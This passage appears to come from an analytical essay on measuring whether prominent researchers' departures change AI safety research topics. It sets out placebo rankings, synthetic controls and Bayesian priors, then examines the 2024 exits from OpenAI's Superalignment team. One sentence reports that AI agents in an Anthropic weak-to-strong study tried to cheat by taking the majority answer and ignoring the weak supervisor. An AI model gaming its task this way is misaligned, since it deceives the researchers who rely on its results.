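1. Estimate the effect of the exit on the treated topic.
2. Pretend that one of the control topics lost its star on the same date, and estimate the "effect" in the same way.
3. Repeat this for every control topic.
4. Rank all the estimates by size, ignoring their sign. The p-value is the fraction of topics, including the treated one, with an estimate at least as large as the treated topic's.

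Suppose two of 24 control topics changed by at least as much as the treated topic. The p-value is then 3/25, or 0.12, so a change of this size isn't especially unusual.

With $J$ control topics, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J+1), so reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls. Alvarez and colleagues ask for at least 20, which puts the smallest possible p-value just below that threshold. Silva's classification divides AI safety into 19 topics. If one of them lost a prominent researcher, the other 18 would be the controls, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/19, or 0.053. The topic could change more than any other and still not reach significance. Dividing the field more finely would provide more controls, but each would have fewer papers and noisier data. Some of the controls will also have lost prominent researchers.

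The ranking also assumes that every topic was equally likely to lose a prominent researcher. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) examines this assumption in a well-known study of a Californian cigarette tax. California ranked first of 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. Under the paper's own version of the test, the result could stop being significant if a state's chance of being the treated one could be about 1.4 times an equal share.

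Alignment topics' chances of losing their leader could easily differ by more than that, because departures are much more likely at a company in turmoil. If a topic that ranked first of 39 had been three times as likely as average to lose its leader, the p-value in the simple ranking would be 3/39, or 0.077.

Lei and Sudijono's version leaves out two units at a time instead of one. This gives many more comparisons and allows smaller p-values, so it can detect large effects in samples where the ordinary ranking can never reach significance, but it gives a weaker guarantee against false positives in any particular dataset. It might help with 15 or 20 alignment topics, but it wouldn't make their paper counts less noisy.

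### From a ranking to a range of effects

An investigator usually wants to know how large the effect could be, as well as whether it is significant. Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, use the control groups to find the plausible effect sizes too. They run the regression and treat the unexplained parts of the control groups' changes as a sample of the noise in the treated group. An effect size is plausible if, after accounting for it, the treated group's unexplained change is similar to the controls'.

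Their example is a scholarship in the US state of Georgia. Comparing Georgia with 40 other states and the District of Columbia, they estimated that the scholarship raised college attendance by 7.8 percentage points. The usual method, with standard errors clustered by state, gave a 95% interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points. For the same data and estimate, their method gave an interval of −1 to 21 points, which is compatible with no effect.

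The method works only if the treated group is about as noisy as the controls, which it often isn't when they differ in size. By the Poisson formula, a before-and-after comparison has a standard error of about 0.45 for a topic with 10 papers a year and 0.14 for one with 100. If the treated topic is small and the controls are large, an ordinary fluctuation will look like an effect of the departure.

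Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction that Ferman and Pinto published in 2019. It uses the control groups to estimate how noise depends on size, then rescales each control's unexplained change to the size of the treated group. In this example, an unexplained change of 0.20 in a topic with 100 papers would count as about 0.63 for a topic with 10. The correction needs many controls because it has to estimate both the noise and how it varies with size. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) adapts both methods to events on different dates, an extension that an alignment study would need.

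If there are several independent exits, the investigator can also check whether their estimated effects have the same sign. If exits have no effect, and chance is equally likely to push each estimate up or down, six estimates will all have the same sign with probability 2/64, or about 0.03. With five, the probability is 2/32, or about 0.06, so this test needs at least six exits to reach the 5% level. It doesn't require treated and control topics to be equally noisy, but with only six exits, one estimate with the opposite sign makes the result insignificant.

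Another option is to compare the change after an exit with the topic's earlier fluctuations. This works for long, stable series. With half-yearly counts, it would take about ten years of data to reach a p-value of 0.05, and few alignment topics have existed in a recognisable form for that long. Monthly counts would provide more data points, but most would be tiny. The method also assumes that fluctuations before and after the exit are similar, which is doubtful in such a fast-growing field.

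### Building a better control from several topics

When no single topic has followed the same path as the treated one, the investigator can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of control topics. The investigator chooses weights that are never negative and add up to one, so that the average matches the treated topic as closely as possible before the exit.

In this invented example, the mix is three-quarters topic A and one-quarter topic B:

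| Papers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic A | 16 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Topic B | 32 | 48 | 52 | 96 |
| Mix of A and B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Treated topic | 20 | 30 | 40 | 48 |

The mix matches the treated topic exactly for three years and then reaches 60 papers, while the treated topic reaches 48, an estimated fall of 20%. To judge whether that fall is unusual, the investigator can build a mix for every control topic in the same way and use the placebo ranking.

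A mix of control topics can match the treated topic perfectly before the exit by fitting its random fluctuations, which won't continue afterwards. This is a risk with 20 control topics and only three years of data, because so many mixes are possible. Economists call this over-fitting, and *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) discusses how to prevent it and how to validate the results. One check is to choose the weights using only years 1 and 2, then see whether the mix predicts year 3. If the prediction is off by 20% before anyone has left, a 20% gap afterwards is very weak evidence that the departure had an effect.

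Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that applying the method without regard to the setting and the data can produce misleading estimates. One difficulty in alignment is that a mix of topics can never be larger than its largest component. If a topic as large as interpretability lost a prominent researcher, few mixes of other topics could match its paper count. The investigator could match growth rates instead, but not if the affected topic had been growing faster than all the others.

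### Starting from the biomedical estimate

Alvarez and colleagues note that some recent work on few treated units takes a Bayesian approach. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The biomedical study is a natural source for the prior. When both the prior and the data are roughly normal on the log scale, the updated estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{m/s^2 + y/\sigma^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

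where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, $y$ is the observed effect and $\sigma$ is its standard error. Whichever of the two is more precise gets more weight.

Suppose non-collaborators' papers fall by 30% relative to the control after one exit, with the same standard error of 0.22 as before. The table shows what three investigators would conclude from that exit, and from ten independent exits with an average fall of 30%.

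| Prior | 95% range of the prior | Estimate after one exit | Estimate after ten exits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment is just like biomedicine | +2.5% to +15% | +8% | +2% |
| Biomedicine is a rough guide | −40% to +95% | −18% | −28% |
| Exits usually change little | −18% to +22% | −6% | −21% |

After one exit, the answer depends mostly on the investigator's prior, and investigators can disagree even about whether there was a rise or a fall. The first investigator barely adjusts to a 30% fall and still reports a rise. After ten exits, the other two mostly agree, but the first still disagrees with them.

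The first prior is much too narrow. It accounts for uncertainty about the average effect in biomedicine, but not for uncertainty about whether deaths in biomedicine resemble resignations in alignment. The second prior is easier to defend, but its width is a guess, so a report should show the results for several priors, as the table does.

Bayesian models can also pool exits that have different effects. Each estimate moves towards the average across all the exits, and noisier estimates move further. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.20 around their average and each estimate has a standard error of 0.22, each estimate moves a little over half the way. This stops one freak result from dominating the report. But the analyst has to supply the 0.20, because a handful of exits is too few to estimate how much the true effects vary. The model also has to treat exits from one team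 in one month as related, or it will understate the uncertainty, as any other method would.

### How free choices produce false findings

These calculations assume a single test. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A researcher can easily run 20 tests without noticing. Two definitions of a star, three ways to draw the boundary of a topic, three time windows and four measures of direction give 72 possible analyses. Because the analyses use overlapping data, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for 72 independent tests, but it is still well above 5%. Someone who tries a few, sees a striking fall in one and reports only that one may sincerely believe it was the obvious analysis all along.

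Choices that seem purely technical can decide whether a result counts as significant. Lei and Sudijono discuss a textbook method that subtracts a random amount from the placebo p-value to make it less coarse, and they point out that a researcher could pick a random seed that gives a favourable result. They also note that researchers often drop control units that fit poorly before the event. If an investigator drops five of 22 control topics, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/23 (0.043) to 1/18 (0.056), which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

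Correcting for many tests makes real shifts harder to detect. The simplest correction for 20 tests divides the threshold by 20, which gives 0.0025. A placebo ranking would need 399 control topics to reach that. In the example with 40 papers a year, the smallest rise detectable after one exit would go up from 87% to about 137%. Choosing one main test in advance makes more sense.

### What a plan must fix in advance

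Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. For this question, researchers have to make at least the following choices in the plan. The rules on the right are examples, and others could be just as good.

| Choice | Example of a rule |
| --- | --- |
| Which exits | Every exit by a star between two dates, with stars chosen from records up to the previous December |
| Date of the exit | The day colleagues learned of it, or the public announcement if that day is unknown |
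| What counts as one event | All exits from the same organisation within 90 days |
| Topics | Labels from one language model with saved instructions, applied to papers from all years at once |
| Controls | At least 20 topics of similar size whose stars were still there on the exit date, with no later removals for poor fit |
| Main outcome | Papers by non-collaborators, dated by first public version |
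| Period | Two years before the exit, and months 7 to 30 after it |
| Test | A placebo ranking at the 5% level |
| No important change | The whole 95% interval lies between −25% and +25% |

The last row matters because, when power is low, people can otherwise interpret a result however they like. A supporter of the renewal theory could call a statistically insignificant rise promising, while a sceptic could call it proof that nothing happened. With a margin set in advance, researchers would have to report most small studies as inconclusive.

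An analysis plan is less convincing for older departures, because the papers are already public and anyone who follows the field has some idea of what happened. It helps somewhat if someone who doesn't know which topics lost a prominent researcher draws the topic boundaries and chooses the controls. The departures of autumn 2026 are better suited to a real pre-registration, because little of the research they might affect has been published. But they are only a few related events, and a plan doesn't increase statistical power or make the timing of departures random.

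### Interviews and the history of single projects

Interviews and project records can help explain why a topic changed, even when only one researcher has left, whereas counts are poorly suited to this. An investigator could list every project a team had under way on the day its leader left, then find out which ones continued, who took them over, and when and why the others stopped.

The most useful evidence is evidence that only one explanation predicts. If a project stopped because of a budget cut, its computing allocation should have fallen before the leader left. If the project depended on the leader's ideas, it may have kept its computing power and staff but stalled at the next difficult decision. If outsiders had stayed away because of the leader, some of them should have old drafts or rejected proposals on the topic that they returned to after hearing about the departure.

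Dated records are generally more reliable than memories. Suppose former team members would blame the leader's exit 80% of the time if the exit ended the project, and 50% of the time if a budget cut did. An interview in which one of them blames the exit multiplies the odds that the exit, rather than a budget cut, was responsible by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A dated email showing that the project's computing power was halved two months before the exit could shift the odds much further toward the budget cut.

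People who left in protest may exaggerate the damage, while those who stayed have reasons to say that everything is fine. Some may be unable to discuss internal matters. Both groups know what happened afterward, which affects what they remember. When someone says "we would have done it anyway", they are guessing about the same counterfactual that the statistical methods try to estimate. Accounts from former colleagues who have discussed the departure with each other are also not independent.

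Famous projects are easier to trace than obscure ones, and an abandoned idea may leave no trace at all. The list of projects should therefore come from records made before the researcher left, not from what people later remember as important. It would also help to interview a similar team whose leader stayed, because research projects are often abandoned anyway. If that team dropped four of its ten projects over the same period, dropping the same share after a departure would not be unusual.

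Interviews with outsiders are harder to arrange but probably more valuable. Those who entered the topic are easy to find from their papers, but the investigator also needs to interview people who considered entering and decided against it. Contacting authors on neighbouring topics or applicants whom funders turned down might help find them. If they say they never thought about the star when deciding, deterrence becomes a less likely explanation, even if the number of outsiders' papers rose sharply.

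## The 2024 departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team as a test case

Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024, and the company closed the team the same week. One of them, Jan Leike, continued much of the team's agenda at Anthropic, and researchers elsewhere have kept publishing on it. The public record shows where some of the work went, but not whether the departures changed how much of it researchers did.

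### From launch to closure

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, with Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, in charge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it at a large scale. The agenda had four main parts:

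- scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they can't easily check
- generalisation, or how models extend what people have taught them to tasks that people can't supervise
- automated searches for bad behaviour and for its causes inside a model
- deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's methods would catch them

Some of the Superalignment team's research directions were older than the team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike's previous team at OpenAI already worked on AI assistance for human evaluators and on AI that does alignment research. Most members of that earlier team joined the Superalignment team.

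OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to that much and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year or most of it in the fourth year. If most of it was due in the fourth year, a small share in the first year would not have broken the promise. The sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI did not comment.

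The team's first paper, published in December 2023, introduced weak-to-strong generalisation. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, which nobody can yet test directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small model in place of the human. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

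$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

In an invented example, if the small model scored 60%, the large model trained on its labels scored 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels scored 90%, the PGR would be 15/30, or 0.5. On 22 language tasks, the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also rewarded the large model for confidence in its own predictions. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues warn that their test may be too easy, because the large models had already learned from text showing human-level performance.

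The code for the experiment is public, so anyone can run it with other pairs of models. Outsiders could enter the topic without access to OpenAI's systems.

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant programme for outside research on weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight, according to its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million each. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* noted that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation.

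The team began losing people before May 2024. NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models*, repeating a report by The Information, says that OpenAI had let go of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who both co-wrote the paper. OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May, and Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, reports that Leike posted "I resigned" almost immediately afterwards. Three days later, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The team still had about 25 members.

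By the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic. He said his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). John Schulman took over as scientific lead for alignment at OpenAI, but in August he left for Anthropic too.

### Which exit, and when

Leike's announced duties make clear that he left OpenAI but stayed in the field and on the topic. Sutskever's case is less clear. OpenAI said only that he had "something personally meaningful" to work on, and he then helped to start Safe Superintelligence Inc. The name suggests that he stayed in the field, but it does not show whether he continued with the same topics or would publish the results.

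Sutskever's departure date is also less obvious. In November 2023 he voted to remove Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Kahn's sources say that Sutskever never came back to work or helped direct the team after that. By their account, he left the team about six months before OpenAI announced his exit. He also left before the first weak-to-strong paper, so a study of his effect on that topic would have no papers from before his departure to compare with later ones.

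Under the example plan's 90-day rule, the exits of Sutskever, Leike and Schulman count as a single event.

A rule for choosing stars is also hard to apply to a topic as new as weak-to-strong generalisation. Leike would probably qualify on scalable oversight because he had led OpenAI's earlier alignment team. But at the end of 2023, weak-to-strong generalisation had existed under that name for only about two weeks, so nobody could have led a team on it for a year, and citation rankings would have meant very little.

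### Topics, collaborators and controls

The investigator could define weak-to-strong generalisation narrowly, as research on whether a model can outperform the weaker supervisor that trained it, in which case the topic begins in December 2023. But Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special kind of weakly supervised learning, an established area of machine learning that deals with unreliable labels. Including that whole area would give the topic a long history that has little to do with OpenAI.

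A search for the name would also find papers with other purposes. For example, *DC-W2S* (2026) applies weak-to-strong training to models that reason about biology. An increase in such papers would not mean that alignment research had grown.

Scalable oversight is an older topic, but the meaning of the term has shifted. Burns and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which improves human supervision, from their own approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, which tries to get good behaviour beyond what the supervisor can check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than humans, and treats weak-to-strong supervision as a stand-in for that problem. A keyword count could therefore show scalable oversight growing just because authors had started to use the term more broadly, so the investigator should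 report the two topics separately and together.

The collaborators include everyone who had written with Leike or Sutskever before the departures. The table covers only the 12 people who wrote the 2023 paper. It combines Goldman's list of departures with later reports, including Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

| Authors | Position at OpenAI by late August 2024 | Later work or employer reported |
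| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left in May | Safe Superintelligence Inc. |
| Jan Leike | Left in May | Anthropic; coauthor of a 2026 weak-to-strong study |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left | Coauthor of the same Anthropic study |
| Collin Burns | Left | Anthropic, which he had also left by April 2026 |
| Jeff Wu | Left | None named |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov | Let go before the May exits | None named |
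| Bowen Baker, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar | No departure reported | None named |

At least seven of the 12 had left within nine months of publishing the paper. The last row is less certain, because press reports may have missed some departures. Team members who had never co-authored anything with either leader belong in a separate group, and so do the grant recipients. Many recipients may have been new to the topic, but OpenAI's programme paid them to work on it, so their papers would not be evidence that the departures had made it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

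Good controls are hard to find. Interpretability and robustness are natural candidates, but both were on the team's agenda, so they may have lost some of the same people. Interpretability also received money from the grants, which helps because comparing against a topic with the same funding would remove some of the funding's effect. Theoretical topics were further from these events but have grown much more slowly. AI control is closer in subject but has very few conference papers. A placebo ranking would need at least 20 suitable topics.

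The example plan compares the two years before an exit with months 7 to 30 after it. Here, the later period would run from mid-November 2024 to mid-November 2026. The comparison could work for scalable oversight, but weak-to-strong generalisation had existed under that name for only five months when Leike resigned, so it lacks a full two-year baseline.

An invented example shows how little we could learn from those five months. Suppose outsiders published 5 weak-to-strong papers in them and 60 in the later 24 months, so the monthly rate rose from 1 to 2.5. Meanwhile, a control topic went from 10 papers to 96, or from 2 a month to 4. The estimated effect is (2.5/1)/(4/2), a rise of 25%. Even if the counts had only Poisson noise, the 95% interval would run from a 59% fall to a 283% rise, mostly because there were only five early weak-to-strong papers. The control topic would also need to be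 about as new as weak-to-strong research, since a topic can grow very quickly just after its first paper.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are relative to similar topics, and they leave out the departed leaders' own papers.

| Explanation | At OpenAI | At Anthropic | Among outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The work moved with Leike | Falls | Rises | Little change |
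| The work depended on the old team | Falls | Little change | Little change or a fall |
| The exits made room for newcomers | Collaborators' work falls | Little change | Rises after the exits |
| The exits changed little | Continues in other teams | Little change | Little change |
| OpenAI had already changed its priorities | Starts to fall before May 2024 | Little change | Little change |
| Grants and free code attracted newcomers | Little change | Little change | Rises even without an exit |

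If prominent researchers deter outsiders from working on their topics, Leike's departure should not have led outsiders to publish more, because he was still working on the topic at a rival company. If outsiders did publish more, the grants and the code would be a simpler explanation than his change of employer.

A decline in the work at OpenAI would be harder to interpret, because four of the six rows are consistent with a decline. Knowing when it began would help to separate a change of priorities from an effect of the departures, but papers are a poor guide to that date because of publication delay.

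### Where the agenda went

The clearest continuation is at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether nine AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Leike and Kirchner are two of the five authors, and the study uses the 2023 method as a baseline. It also combines two of the three subjects Leike had announced for his new team.

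Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas in Anthropic's production training, they found no significant improvement. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem and ignoring the weak supervisor.

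In this study, the question has stayed much the same since 2023, but the research method has changed considerably. The study also shows a problem with excluding a prominent researcher's own papers, because excluding Leike's would remove the best public evidence that his agenda continued at Anthropic. His later papers should be counted separately.

Some of Anthropic's work on these subjects predates Leike's arrival. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, published a paper on measuring progress in scalable oversight, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites. An investigator would have to estimate how much Anthropic would have done without him.

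Researchers elsewhere took up weak-to-strong generalisation quickly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared in the same month as the departures, so work on it almost certainly began before Leike resigned. The references in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) list at least four more theoretical papers that appeared at ICML and NeurIPS by the end of 2025, none of them by anyone who had worked on the 2023 paper.

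Later theory has mostly tried to explain the original result. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels makes the strong model copy its errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the method fails unless the strong model has already learned useful structure from other data. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the weak labels bring out knowledge that the strong model already has, much as Burns and colleagues suggested.

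This looks a little like the pattern in biomedicine, where outsiders worked on the star's topic using ideas from elsewhere. But weak-to-strong generalisation had almost no literature of its own in early 2024, so anyone who wrote about it had to rely on work from other topics. Measuring ideas by references therefore can't distinguish renewal from the normal beginnings of a new topic.

Later papers also covered scalable oversight. In 2024, Leike and five coauthors published a paper on using language models to find bugs in other models' output. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites a paper by another group that combined scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalisation. These examples show that work on both topics continued, but not how much. There appears to be no published count of papers on weak-to-strong generalisation, and a list of papers found by name can't show a trend.

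The outcome at OpenAI is less clear. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining staff could work on similar projects in other teams. When Schulman resigned, he said that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to NBC DFW. Altman had said a few days earlier that OpenAI still intended to keep 20% of its computing power for safety initiatives. However, that category is much broader than the original agenda and could include tests of current products.

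### How strong the other explanations are

A change in OpenAI's priorities is the strongest alternative explanation to an exit effect. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, while one said that the team had faced it from the start. If the shortage worsened that winter, it could have reduced output in late 2024 even if Leike had stayed. A constant shortage could not easily explain a later fall in output, because the team produced the weak-to-strong paper despite it.

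The shortage of computing power might be an effect of losing Sutskever. Kahn's sources said that he was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. If they are right, a study of Sutskever's exit should count the shortage as part of its effect, while a study of Leike's exit six months later should treat it as a confounder. A study that treats the two departures as one event can't show which of them mattered more.

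After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach to safety that emphasised testing models under development over theoretical methods for future ones. That approach would have moved people away from weak-to-strong generalisation regardless of who led the team. But the statement came after the departures, so it can't prove that the company had already decided on the change.

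The dates alone also cannot establish whether OpenAI closed the team because it had no leaders or because it wanted a different structure anyway. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had also dispersed safety teams or their work. This makes the second explanation more plausible, but OpenAI closed its team within days of losing both leaders, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

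The grants are probably the strongest rival explanation for work by outsiders. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to Aschenbrenner's announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, on For Our Posterity. If a typical project took a year, many of the resulting papers would have appeared in 2025, within the period the example plan checks for effects of the departures. The programme's $10 million could have funded anything from 5 grants of the largest size to 100 of the smallest, which is a lot for such a new topic.

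The grant applications would also be an unusually good test of whether the departures deterred people, because everyone who applied had become interested while Leike was still at OpenAI. If most of the outsiders who later published had applied, the departures did not draw them in. Rejected applicants would be especially informative, because the grants did not pay for their later work.

Reasoning models are a later complication. OpenAI released its first, trained to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. This may have drawn researchers away from older experiments on simple labels, or given weak-to-strong methods a new use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* cites work on using weak supervision to encourage strong reasoning, so at least some researchers saw that use. Reasoning models could therefore have affected this topic more than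 its controls.

The number of papers on a topic could rise a lot without any of these causes, because the whole field is growing. Safety papers at the conferences Silva studied grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, so a topic with 5 papers in 2023 would have needed 40 in 2025 to keep the same share.

### Which records would decide the question

The public record indicates that Leike's agenda continued at Anthropic, with help from at least one of his co-authors on the 2023 paper, and that outsiders had begun to work on the topic by the month of the exits. It doesn't show that OpenAI did less of this work because the team's leaders left, that outsiders did more because of the exits, or that the field would have produced more if the team had continued.

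Several private records could narrow down the answer:

- **Project lists.** A list of the team's projects in November 2023 and May 2024 would show which ones stopped before Leike resigned, which stopped afterwards, and which continued under another name.
- **Computing budgets.** Quarterly allocations and refused requests would show whether the shortage worsened after Sutskever stopped work. Records for other research teams would show whether the whole company was short of computing power.
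- **Staff transfers.** These would show what the roughly 25 remaining members did next. If most of them kept the same projects until they chose to leave, closing the team mattered less than it seemed to.
- **Publication requests.** These would show whether staff finished fewer papers or OpenAI approved fewer.
- **Anthropic's plans from early 2024.** If the company had already approved a weak-to-strong project before hiring Leike, his arrival explains less of its later work.
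- **Grant applications and awards.** Together with the papers' acknowledgements, these would show how many outsiders had planned to enter before May 2024.

The computing budgets and project lists would help most in explaining what happened at OpenAI. If the projects kept their computing power until May 2024 and stopped soon after Leike left, the case for an exit effect would be much stronger, though the team's closure would still be part of the explanation. If most of the projects had lost their computing power by February, his resignation was probably a result of their decline.
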